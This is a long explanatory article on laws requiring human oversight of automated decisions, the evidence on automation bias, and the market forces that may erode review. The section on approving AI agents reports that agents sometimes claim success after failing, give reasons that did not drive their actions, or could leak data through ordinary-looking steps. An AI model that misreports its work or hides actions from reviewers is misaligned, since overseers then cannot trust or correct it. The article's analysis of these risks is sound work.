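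The idea of banning "robo bosses" was popular and easy to understand, but few voters would have noticed when the bill's wording changed from "investigation" to "corroborate". An issue can get wide public attention while its details get little, and opponents with good lawyers have more influence over those details. The record doesn't prove that the Chamber's coalition caused these changes, because the bill's supporters also had to avoid a second veto.

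Unions can still bargain over the human review requirement, because a collective agreement can waive it if the waiver is explicit and the agreement covers pay and working conditions and protects workers from algorithmic discrimination. A union could use this to negotiate better protection suited to a particular workplace, or it could give up human review in exchange for higher pay.

Illinois has also passed an audit law, and Utah legislators are considering whether to make audits of AI companies mandatory. Because a company would pay its own auditor, they have to decide how to stop it from choosing a lenient one. Schruers adds that an audit needs an agreed standard to measure the company against. If Congress adopted the original FRONTIER Act, states would lose much of their freedom to experiment with such requirements for AI developers.

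### What "solely automated" means in Europe

Europe has had a general rule on automated decisions for much longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Being refused a loan or a job can count as such an effect.

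There are three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract, when a law authorises it, and when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the case and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. It applies when software rejects a job applicant, but not when software recommends rejection and a manager considers the case before agreeing. European data protection authorities say that a company can't avoid the rule by having someone approve the software's decisions as a formality, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

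Proving that a human played only a token role can take years. Some Uber drivers in Britain and Portugal claimed that the company's software had dismissed them. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted Uber's account that its staff had made the decisions. Two years later an appeal court found that the human role in several of the cases was hardly more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed a gap in people's protection against automated decisions in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit-rating company. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, people could lose their protection whenever one company calculated the score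 and another issued the refusal.

The ruling moves European law closer to the second part of California's test. "Draws strongly", like "primarily relies", can cover a decision in which a human took part, and it is just as vague. A lender that rejects nearly everyone with a low score probably draws strongly on the score, but the court didn't say whether a lender that overrides one score in five does too.

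### A stronger rule, postponed

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act goes further because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit scoring or policing, must design them so that people can oversee their use effectively. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera with a database, two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

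These duties were due to begin for most high-risk systems in August 2026. Companies complained that the technical standards they needed weren't ready, and the EU postponed the duties in an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, less than a week before the deadline. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as employment, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, a delay of one year.

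Britain has loosened its version of the older rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows solely automated decisions, which were previously restricted, as long as safeguards are in place. Organisations must tell people about significant decisions and let them challenge those decisions and ask for a human to intervene. The stricter approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive information, such as data on health or ethnicity. The act counts a decision as solely automated if no human was *meaningfully* involved, which makes token approval harder to defend. But for most automated decisions, it requires human involvement only after the decision has been made, and only if the person affected asks for it.

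| Measure | Binding? | Whom it covers | When it applies | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | No | Six companies | Signed September 2026 | Nobody, in law |
| California's 2025 frontier AI law | Yes | Developers of the most advanced models | From January 2026 | State attorney general |
| California's SB 947 | Yes | Employers, when they discipline or dismiss employees | From July 2027 | Labor commissioner and public prosecutors |
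| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Organisations making solely automated, significant decisions about people | Since May 2018 | National data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Yes, once it applies | Providers of high-risk systems | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national market surveillance authorities |
| UK's 2025 act | Yes | Organisations making such decisions under UK law | Since February 2026 | The data protection regulator and courts |

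### Can the law catch up?

An optimist would say that safety laws have usually come late and then worked. Britain first limited working hours for apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but it didn't appoint professional factory inspectors until 1833. American steamboat boilers were exploding by the 1810s. Congress passed a weak law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852, with licensed engineers and a proper inspection service. On this view, today's AI laws have the gaps one would expect in a first attempt.

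In the Brookings essay *History’s message about regulating AI*, Tom Wheeler agrees that regulation followed earlier technologies once they harmed the public, but he doubts that AI will allow as much time. He gives the example of the spindle, a characteristic machine of the first Industrial Revolution, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe and so gave societies time to adjust. The example somewhat overstates how much time people had, since British mill workers lived with the machines long before they reached other continents. His general point still seems right. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than six and a half years before the Act's main duties on human oversight will apply. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating the text, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models.

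Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the December panel, similarly objected to overriding state laws for three years, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

Some laws, however, precede the technology they restrict. In 1978 France prohibited administrative and private decisions that judged a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, decades before most employers could have bought software to do it. Article 22 descends partly from that law. Such rules remain useful because they describe a decision and its effect on a person, whatever technology produces it. Wheeler likewise recommends regulating a technology's effects. A threshold such as 10²⁶ operations may become outdated, because developers could learn to build an equally dangerous model with less computing power.

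The optimistic reading is therefore fairly convincing for decisions about loans, jobs and benefits. The rules have gaps, but courts can close some of them, and someone wrongly dismissed by software can at least receive compensation later. The optimistic reading is much less convincing for an AI system that could cause a catastrophe, because a better law afterwards would come too late. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would let the commerce secretary act beforehand, but neither chamber has passed the bill.

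## Does a required overseer catch the machine's mistakes?

Many rules on automated decisions depend on a human reviewer noticing when the machine is wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that call for such a reviewer with research on how people work with algorithms. The documents rarely cited that research, and those that did mostly expressed doubts about human oversight.

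| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does | 20 | An agency can avoid the rule by adding someone who clicks "approve" |
| Stress officials' discretion to override the machine | 14 | People often override it in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No document defines it, and experiments suggest that its usual ingredients, such as explanations, don't help much |

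The counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. Green didn't draw a random sample, and ten of the 41 documents concern American risk-scoring tools that he included because they were controversial.

A reviewer needs the skill to judge the case and an employer who doesn't punish disagreement, as well as the time, information and authority described earlier. Most rules guarantee only the authority. The information should also come from somewhere other than the machine. California's new law on dismissals doesn't require this, so a mistake in the data could get past both the software and the reviewer.

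### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In many American states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former staff to report how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews. A computer program called PXDX checked each test or treatment against a list of those Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis, and marked the claim for denial if it wasn't on the list. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

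Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a ..."

One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, whose $350 blood test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. Cigna called the test unnecessary and rejected his first appeal because he had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer decided in his favour and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. A low appeal rate is therefore weak evidence that the denials were correct.

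Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that nobody went without care, because the reviews took place after treatment. It also said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to elaborate. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse payments that Cigna had a right to refuse. The documents don't show how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Cigna members later sued the company in California over the system, The Hospitalist reported.

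Even when Cigna's doctors examined cases one by one, they had little time. The company's targets for early 2022 included four minutes to decide whether to approve a treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Debby Day, who reviewed claims there for 15 years, said her bosses put her on a performance plan after she fell behind her colleagues. Cigna called her a "disgruntled" former employee and said its policies did not encourage denials, according to Newser.

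A speed target can penalise disagreement even if no manager intends it to, because agreeing with the machine takes a click, while disagreeing means reading the file and explaining why. Some American agencies also require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. That may prevent careless overrides, but it gives a busy reviewer another reason to agree.

### Deferring to a machine that is usually right

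Reviewers with plenty of time still miss errors because of automation bias. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake. In an *omission error*, a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't report it. In a *commission error*, a person follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a classic experiment that measured both. In it, 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. They had to keep a marker on a moving target, watch a set of gauges and press a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced each event and recommended a response. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges were always right.

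Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students guessed that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable, so they didn't do this because they overestimated it. The aid improved their overall performance, with correct responses to about 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for students who worked alone, but it made them much worse at catching the failures that were left. Professionals with more at stake might be more careful than these students, who were earning course credit.

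Results for airline pilots were only partly more reassuring. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights, and found that making some of them more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, which suggests that naming a responsible person in a rule may do little unless that person feels responsible. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing evidence that had never appeared, so a reviewer may sincerely but wrongly believe they have checked something.

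Adding a second person may not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't report and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss unreported events. The second pilot or conductor whom unions fought to keep can take over from a sick colleague, but may be a weaker check on the computer.

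The same bias affects doctors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on AI in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a more recent experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, radiologists at every experience level got about 80% right. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got about 20% right and very experienced ones about 45%.

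AI's mistakes can still mislead doctors who have been taught about AI. In a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025), doctors with about 20 hours of AI training worked through six written cases with a language model's advice. Those whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored about 73%, while those given only correct advice scored about 85%. The trial had no group working without the model, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better on their own.

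In hiring experiments, people also often followed biased advice. For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), researchers at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose job candidates, in some cases with advice from a simulated AI system. With no advice or unbiased advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at about the same rate. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90% of the time. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy on hiring and lending decisions. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system's advice as a fair one's.

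Bias is particularly hard for a reviewer to catch because it seldom shows in a single case. A recruiter who sees one rejected applicant can't tell that the software rejects similar applicants from another group half as often. Somebody has to compare hundreds of decisions to find that out.

### Fewer faults, less practice

Overseers can become worse at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch an automated system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are multitasking and when they are near the end of a shift. A reviewer who handles 100 cases a day would come across two errors a day if the machine got one case in 50 wrong. If it got one in 5,000 wrong, the reviewer would come across one every ten working weeks, after approving thousands of correct decisions.

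In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. The machine takes over the routine work that would keep operators in practice, but leaves them responsible for the rare cases in which it fails, which are often the hardest.

Medicine now has some direct evidence of lost skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how often doctors in Polish clinics found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies done without AI. The rate fell from 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced an AI detection tool to 22.4% after the tool came into routine use. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign rather than proof, because the study had no control group and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods.

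Relying on software does more harm to the skills of new staff than to those of experienced staff. An experienced claims officer can remember how to assess a file without software, but a new recruit whose whole job is approving the software's assessments may never learn how. The recruit will eventually replace the experienced officer.

### When a reviewer adds errors

Reviewers can also do harm by overturning correct decisions. In a hypothetical case, a machine makes 1,000 decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and catches 12 of the errors, but also overturns 49 (5%) of the 980 correct decisions. With 8 of the machine's errors remaining and 49 added by the reviewer, the total rises from 20 to 57.

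The table changes one feature of this example at a time.

| Arrangement | Errors caught | Correct decisions overturned | Errors at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| The original reviewer | 12 | 49 | 57 |
| A reviewer who catches every error | 20 | 49 | 49 |
| A reviewer who wrongly overturns only 1% | 12 | about 10 | about 18 |
| The original reviewer, seeing only 100 doubtful cases that contain 15 of the errors | 9 | about 4 | about 15 |
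| The original reviewer with a worse machine that makes 100 errors | 60 | 45 | 85 |

Catching more errors isn't enough, because even a reviewer who catches all 20 makes things worse. The rate of wrongful overturning matters most, since there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one. A reviewer who catches 12 errors has to wrongly overturn fewer than 12 correct decisions, or about 1.2% of them, to be of any use. In general, review reduces the number of errors if

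e × c > (1 − e) × f

where e is the machine's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and f is the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. With c at 60% and f at 5%, the machine has to be wrong more than about 7.7% of the time before this reviewer helps.

An error count treats all errors as equally harmful, but often they aren't. The original reviewer is worth having if each uncaught error does more than about four times as much harm as a wrongly overturned decision (49 ÷ 12 ≈ 4.1). A benefits office might accept that ratio, because cancelling a genuine debt costs it some money, while a false accusation of fraud can ruin somebody. The office could also let reviewers cancel accusations but not make new ones.

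Real reviewers often have the weakness in the example. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Any particular override is hard to prove mistaken, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the racial difference is difficult to defend.

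The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the human or the AI.

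The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. One team of researchers got both results with the same experimental design:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

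Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the machine. This weakens the case for human review as a general safeguard, since organisations often adopt a system because it is more accurate than their staff, and then ask the same staff to correct it.

A newer analysis of generative AI, which produces text or images, found much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, put the advantage of people working with AI over people alone at 0.53, and their shortfall against the better of the person or the AI alone at 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 results they collected, because most experiments never tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the figures may contain unnoticed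 errors.

In one trial in Sánchez's review, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The doctors gained little from the model even though it did much better than they did. But the cases were tidy, and a model that does well on them might do worse with a patient who leaves out the important symptom.

Some reviewers catch a machine's errors. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a tool that scores reports of child neglect by the child's risk of ending up in care. Green notes that staff in one evaluation overrode many of the tool's errors. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, which probably helped.

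These averages also leave out rare disasters, which matter for dangerous systems. A person who slightly lowers a machine's accuracy on ordinary cases may still be worth keeping if they would stop the one decision in a million that causes a disaster. But somebody has to check that they would, since disasters are the rarest faults and the reviewer will have had no practice at spotting one.

### Approving everything an AI agent does

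A doctor reviewing a scan has one image and one suggested diagnosis to compare, but an AI agent may take many steps before its user sees any result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains why approving each step is much harder. The user has to follow the agent's overall plan, remember what it has already done and foresee what the next action might lead to, while also doing their own work. The agent produces output faster than a person can read it, and its account of what it is doing may be wrong, because agents sometimes report success after failing or give reasons that didn't determine their actions.

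Suppose an agent takes 300 actions to finish a task and asks permission for each. At 20 seconds per request, the user spends 100 minutes approving them, which may be longer than doing the task unaided. At two seconds per request, approval takes ten minutes, but the user can hardly examine anything. The paper calls the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving actions but stop attending to what they approve. As described earlier, many experienced users of Anthropic's coding agent switch on automatic approval.

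A user who reads every request carefully might still miss a problem. An agent could open a customer list, compress a file, then upload a file to an outside server. Each step looks ordinary, and the user would have to connect them to see that the agent was leaking personal data. Even professional programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

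Careless approvals may also affect future agents, because developers often train or adjust agents using people's approval as a sign that they did well. If tired users approve whatever is short and confident, the developer could end up with an agent that writes short, confident plans. The paper describes this as a risk and doesn't show that it has happened.

Critics of the paper might reply that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. The paper's answer is that a search engine only supplies pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. That seems right, but users might still adapt by learning which actions deserve attention and ignoring the rest, which would be sensible if they chose well.

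### Somebody to reassure the public and take the blame

An organisation can benefit from naming an overseer even if that person catches nothing. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how good its products are for the environment. The phrase doesn't specify what the person sees, when they can intervene or whether their intervention changes anything. Legislators can encourage its use. The EU's proposed directive on liability for AI, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that their systems involved a human.

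Wilson and colleagues recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence there is of that effect. Their paper is an argument about language and doesn't measure how often companies mislead people in this way. But it helps explain why the public may be satisfied once a company has named a human checker.

The nominal overseer also helps to settle who is at fault after a failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared some operators of automated systems to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. These operators take the blame when the system fails, though they had little control over how it behaved. This protects the system's reputation and the people who designed and bought it.

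Green gives an example from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because facial-recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that made the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who called their work "sloppy". The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They could have investigated more carefully, but the chief himself had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time, and his department's leaders chose to use it.

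In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber's safety culture and noted that the company had recently reduced its test crews from two people to one. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, while prosecutors did not charge Uber. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber could have known from decades of research on vigilance that a lone person watching a car drive itself for hours would probably stop paying attention.

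Fear of blame may also make reviewers more deferential, because officials can blame the software for a mistake if they followed it but have nobody else to blame if they overruled it.

### Designs that do better

The MASAI mammography trial shows that a well-designed division of work between radiologists and AI can improve on human review alone. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Generally, one radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read the highest-risk ones. Among nearly 106,000 women, Sánchez reports, the new arrangement found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%. It raised no more false alarms among healthy women, and cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common. The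 trial didn't measure deaths or test the AI alone.

MASAI used *selective review*, which directs people's attention to the cases where it is most likely to help. In the invented example, showing the reviewer only 100 doubtful cases made the reviewer helpful rather than harmful and cut the reading by nine tenths. The weakness is that a person or program has to pick the cases, and an error the machine makes with high confidence may never reach a reviewer. In the example, five of the 20 errors were outside the 100 cases.

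Random *audits* can find errors of that kind. If auditors examine 100 of the other 900 decisions, they have about a 45% chance of finding at least one of the five errors, assuming they recognise an error when they see one. If they do this every month and the error rate stays the same, the chance rises to about 97% within six months. Auditors can also compare groups of decisions to find bias that a reviewer of single cases would miss. Audits come after the decision, so they suit mistakes that an organisation can still correct.

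Organisations can also make reviewers record their own decision before they see the machine's. This keeps the machine's answer from influencing their first judgement, and gives the organisation a record of how often the two disagree. Green cites experiments in which this kind of step improved people's use of algorithms. But it is expensive, because the reviewer has to do the whole job for every case, and users tend to dislike systems that make them think harder. It makes most sense for a small number of serious decisions. When the reviewer and the machine disagree, a third opinion may be needed to settle who is right.

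Organisations can deal with fading vigilance by planting errors. Airports already use software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags, to test screeners and keep them alert. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes the same for people who supervise agents, with a break or more training for anyone who misses too many planted errors. It also recommends rotating staff between tasks and having them regularly work without AI to keep up their skills. The paper warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who know their jobs depend on finding planted errors might also learn to recognise those instead of real faults.

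Making an agent's actions reversible often helps more than having a person approve each one. An agent can edit a copy of a company's files, and its user can review all the changes together before accepting them. The system then needs separate approval only for actions that nobody can undo, such as paying money, deleting the original data or sending an email. In the earlier example, this might replace 300 requests with three or four, few enough for the user to read properly. The hard part is deciding beforehand which actions need separate approval.

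Giving the human and the machine different parts of a task, instead of having one check the other's complete answer, may also help. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this, too few to draw a conclusion. Their 2026 analysis associated some division of labour with better results, but the experiments that used it may have differed in other ways too.

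Green would focus less on individual reviewers and more on whether to adopt a system. Under his proposal, a government agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. It couldn't use the algorithm until the public had reviewed the case and approved it. This would let people refuse a bad system before it harmed anybody, and stop an agency from relying on a reviewer it had never tested. Public approval doesn't guarantee quality, since many Dutch voters wanted the crackdown on benefit fraud that ruined innocent families. The process could also delay algorithms that are fairer than the officials they would assist, so an agency would need to publish the officials' error rate alongside the machine's.

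## Does competition reward oversight or remove it?

Careful review costs money, and a company that pays for it has to compete with companies that don't. If careless companies win customers by being cheaper and faster, oversight may disappear even though most people want it. But companies will keep overseeing their machines, even where no law requires it, if carelessness ruins those that don't.

### Why careless firms might lose

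Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep control of AI because errors are bad for business. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they predict that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's work, just as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running and monitoring machines. Companies will be tempted to hand whole projects to AI, but they take a bigger risk when their staff are less able to follow the work.

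The two authors rely on regulation as well as self-interest. American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboat owners, mines and early airlines competed by skimping on safety. Customers and workers couldn't easily tell which companies were safe, and other people bore much of the cost of accidents. In the authors' view, this kind of competition ended once regulation, such as inspections or liability, made companies bear that cost.

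They doubt that requiring a human to approve every action would work. It removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the human approves actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring that alerts a person when something unusual happens, limits on what a system can access, and automatic shut-offs. These interrupt ordinary work much less, so a company can use them and still compete.

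One of their own examples shows a limit to market discipline, which is that buyers can't punish errors they haven't noticed. The health software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. Hospitals had already bought it by the time these errors were found.

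Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that competition went badly in social media. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and it is hard to prove that an algorithm caused any particular harm. They leave military AI out of their argument because it involves classified capabilities and needs separate analysis, so their optimism doesn't extend to the rivalry between armies described earlier.

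### Why careful firms might lose

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than people at choosing investments and suppliers. A company whose managers insist on understanding each choice will then fall behind one whose managers don't. AI workers are also cheap to copy, and employers owe them no minimum wage or social security contributions, so replacing people can save money even when the AI is no better at the job.

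80,000 Hours, a careers charity, uses a hypothetical example to show how people could lose control of AI systems without anybody deciding to give it up. A financial firm adopts AI trading systems because they beat its human traders, and its competitors copy it. Years later a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

The same process could weaken the public's means of objecting. Kulveit and colleagues point out that about 60% of American GDP pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so companies need people both as workers and as customers. If AI did most of the work, a strike would stop very little. People who had lost their wages would also have less to spend, so companies would have less to fear from a boycott.

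Voting could lose force too if governments no longer needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. The paper compares a future AI-funded government to *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue and can give less attention to their citizens. Government payments could replace lost wages, but people who lived on them would depend on a state that no longer needed them.

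New York's lift operators are a precedent for the argument about strikes. They could shut a building by striking until its owners bought automatic lifts.

The argument about voting is less certain. Political scientists disagree about how much oil weakens democracy. Michael Ross, in *The Oil Curse* (2012), found that it helps autocrats stay in power, while Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no such general effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners have a lot of political influence in rich democracies, though most have stopped working and can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway and its pensioners still depend on millions of working people, and that no country has yet tried to do without workers.

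### A firm's choice in numbers

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a firm would save 3 (say, $3 million) by no longer reviewing its AI system's decisions. If something went wrong and somebody held the firm to account, it would pay a penalty of 20. A firm that cares only about money drops the review when

saving > chance of being held to account × penalty

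If the chance of a penalty is 10%, the expected penalty is 2, so the firm drops the review. At 20%, the expected penalty is 4, so the firm keeps it. The decision changes at 15%, where the expected penalty of 3 equals the cost of the review.

| Situation | Saving | Expected cost to the firm | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of the penalty | 3 | 2 | Drops review |
| 20% chance | 3 | 4 | Keeps review |
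| 20% chance, but competition from faster rivals raises the saving to 5 | 5 | 4 | Drops review |
| 10% chance, and unreviewed mistakes also lose the firm 2 in business | 3 | 4 | Keeps review |
| The same, after a better AI cuts the lost business to 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | Drops review |

The third row represents Kulveit and colleagues' argument, and the fourth represents Narayanan and Kapoor's. The last row is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because, as AI makes fewer everyday mistakes, firms have less commercial reason to review its work, even if a rare disaster remains as likely as before.

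A government can change the firm's choice by making the penalty more likely, but to do that it has to know what the firm is doing. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that governments largely rely on what companies choose to disclose about advanced AI. Researchers can buy a car and take it apart, but they can't rebuild the largest AI models in their own laboratories. She concludes, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor, that ordinary legal methods won't be enough.

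The government could also raise the penalty, but a firm can't pay more than it has. Suppose that review costs 3, that dropping it creates a 10% chance of an accident that does 100 worth of harm, and that courts always hold the firm responsible. The expected harm is 10, so the review is well worth its cost. But a firm that owns only 20 can lose no more than 20, so its expected loss is 2. It drops the review, and other people bear most of the risk. A company whose AI could cause a catastrophe is in this position however rich it is.

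A firm that could pay in full may make the same choice if the people it harms can't trace the cause. If victims identify the cause of only one accident in five, the expected penalty is again 2 (10% × 20% × 100). Cigna's batch denials were somewhat similar because the insurer expected few patients to appeal, and losing an appeal could mean little more than paying the original claim.

The legal economist Steven Shavell, in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), gave two reasons for preferring safety rules to lawsuits. A firm may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, and victims may not sue. A rule avoids both problems because it applies before the accident. His main argument for lawsuits was that companies often know more about their risks than regulators do. That is also true of AI, which makes it hard to write good rules for it.

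### Cruise and Waymo

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is what happened to four companies that developed self-driving cars. Waymo had a reputation for caution and became the leader. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse safety record, and was about to close when they wrote. Uber sold its self-driving unit, and Tesla faced lawsuits and investigations. They think safety helped cause these results.

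Cruise, owned by General Motors, competed with Waymo in San Francisco. In August 2023 a state commission allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials objected, and the fire department complained that the cars got in its crews' way, but neither company had to stop.

On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about six metres. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the cars weren't safe and the company had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise hadn't told it about the dragging at their first meeting. Cruise disputed this, but a law firm it hired found that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and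 hadn't mentioned the dragging aloud.

Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo kept its permits and grew into the large Californian business described earlier.

In the model's terms, the possible penalty was as large as Cruise's whole Californian business, because that business depended on the permit, and the harm was easy to trace because it happened to one person in a public street. But a regulator punished Cruise, rather than the market. There is little sign that passengers had been leaving it for Waymo because of safety. When General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, though losing the permits had contributed to both problems.

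Four companies are also too few to show how much of Waymo's success came from caution. Its parent, Alphabet, could afford to lose money for years, which made caution easier. Tesla remained the world's most valuable carmaker even after a Florida jury ordered it in 2025 to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving its Autopilot driver-assistance system, a verdict Tesla contested.

### Trading too fast for approval

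The stock market fits Kulveit and colleagues' argument well, because competition there removed humans from individual decisions almost completely. People on exchange floors once handled most share trades, but by 2010 computer programs made most American trades, often in a fraction of a second. A high-speed trading firm that asked an employee to approve each order would have missed nearly every price it wanted.

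During the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. According to a joint report by two American regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold faster when others traded more, regardless of price. High-speed traders' programs began passing the contracts among themselves, and the extra trading made the firm's program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Some shares sold for a cent during the crash, and the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

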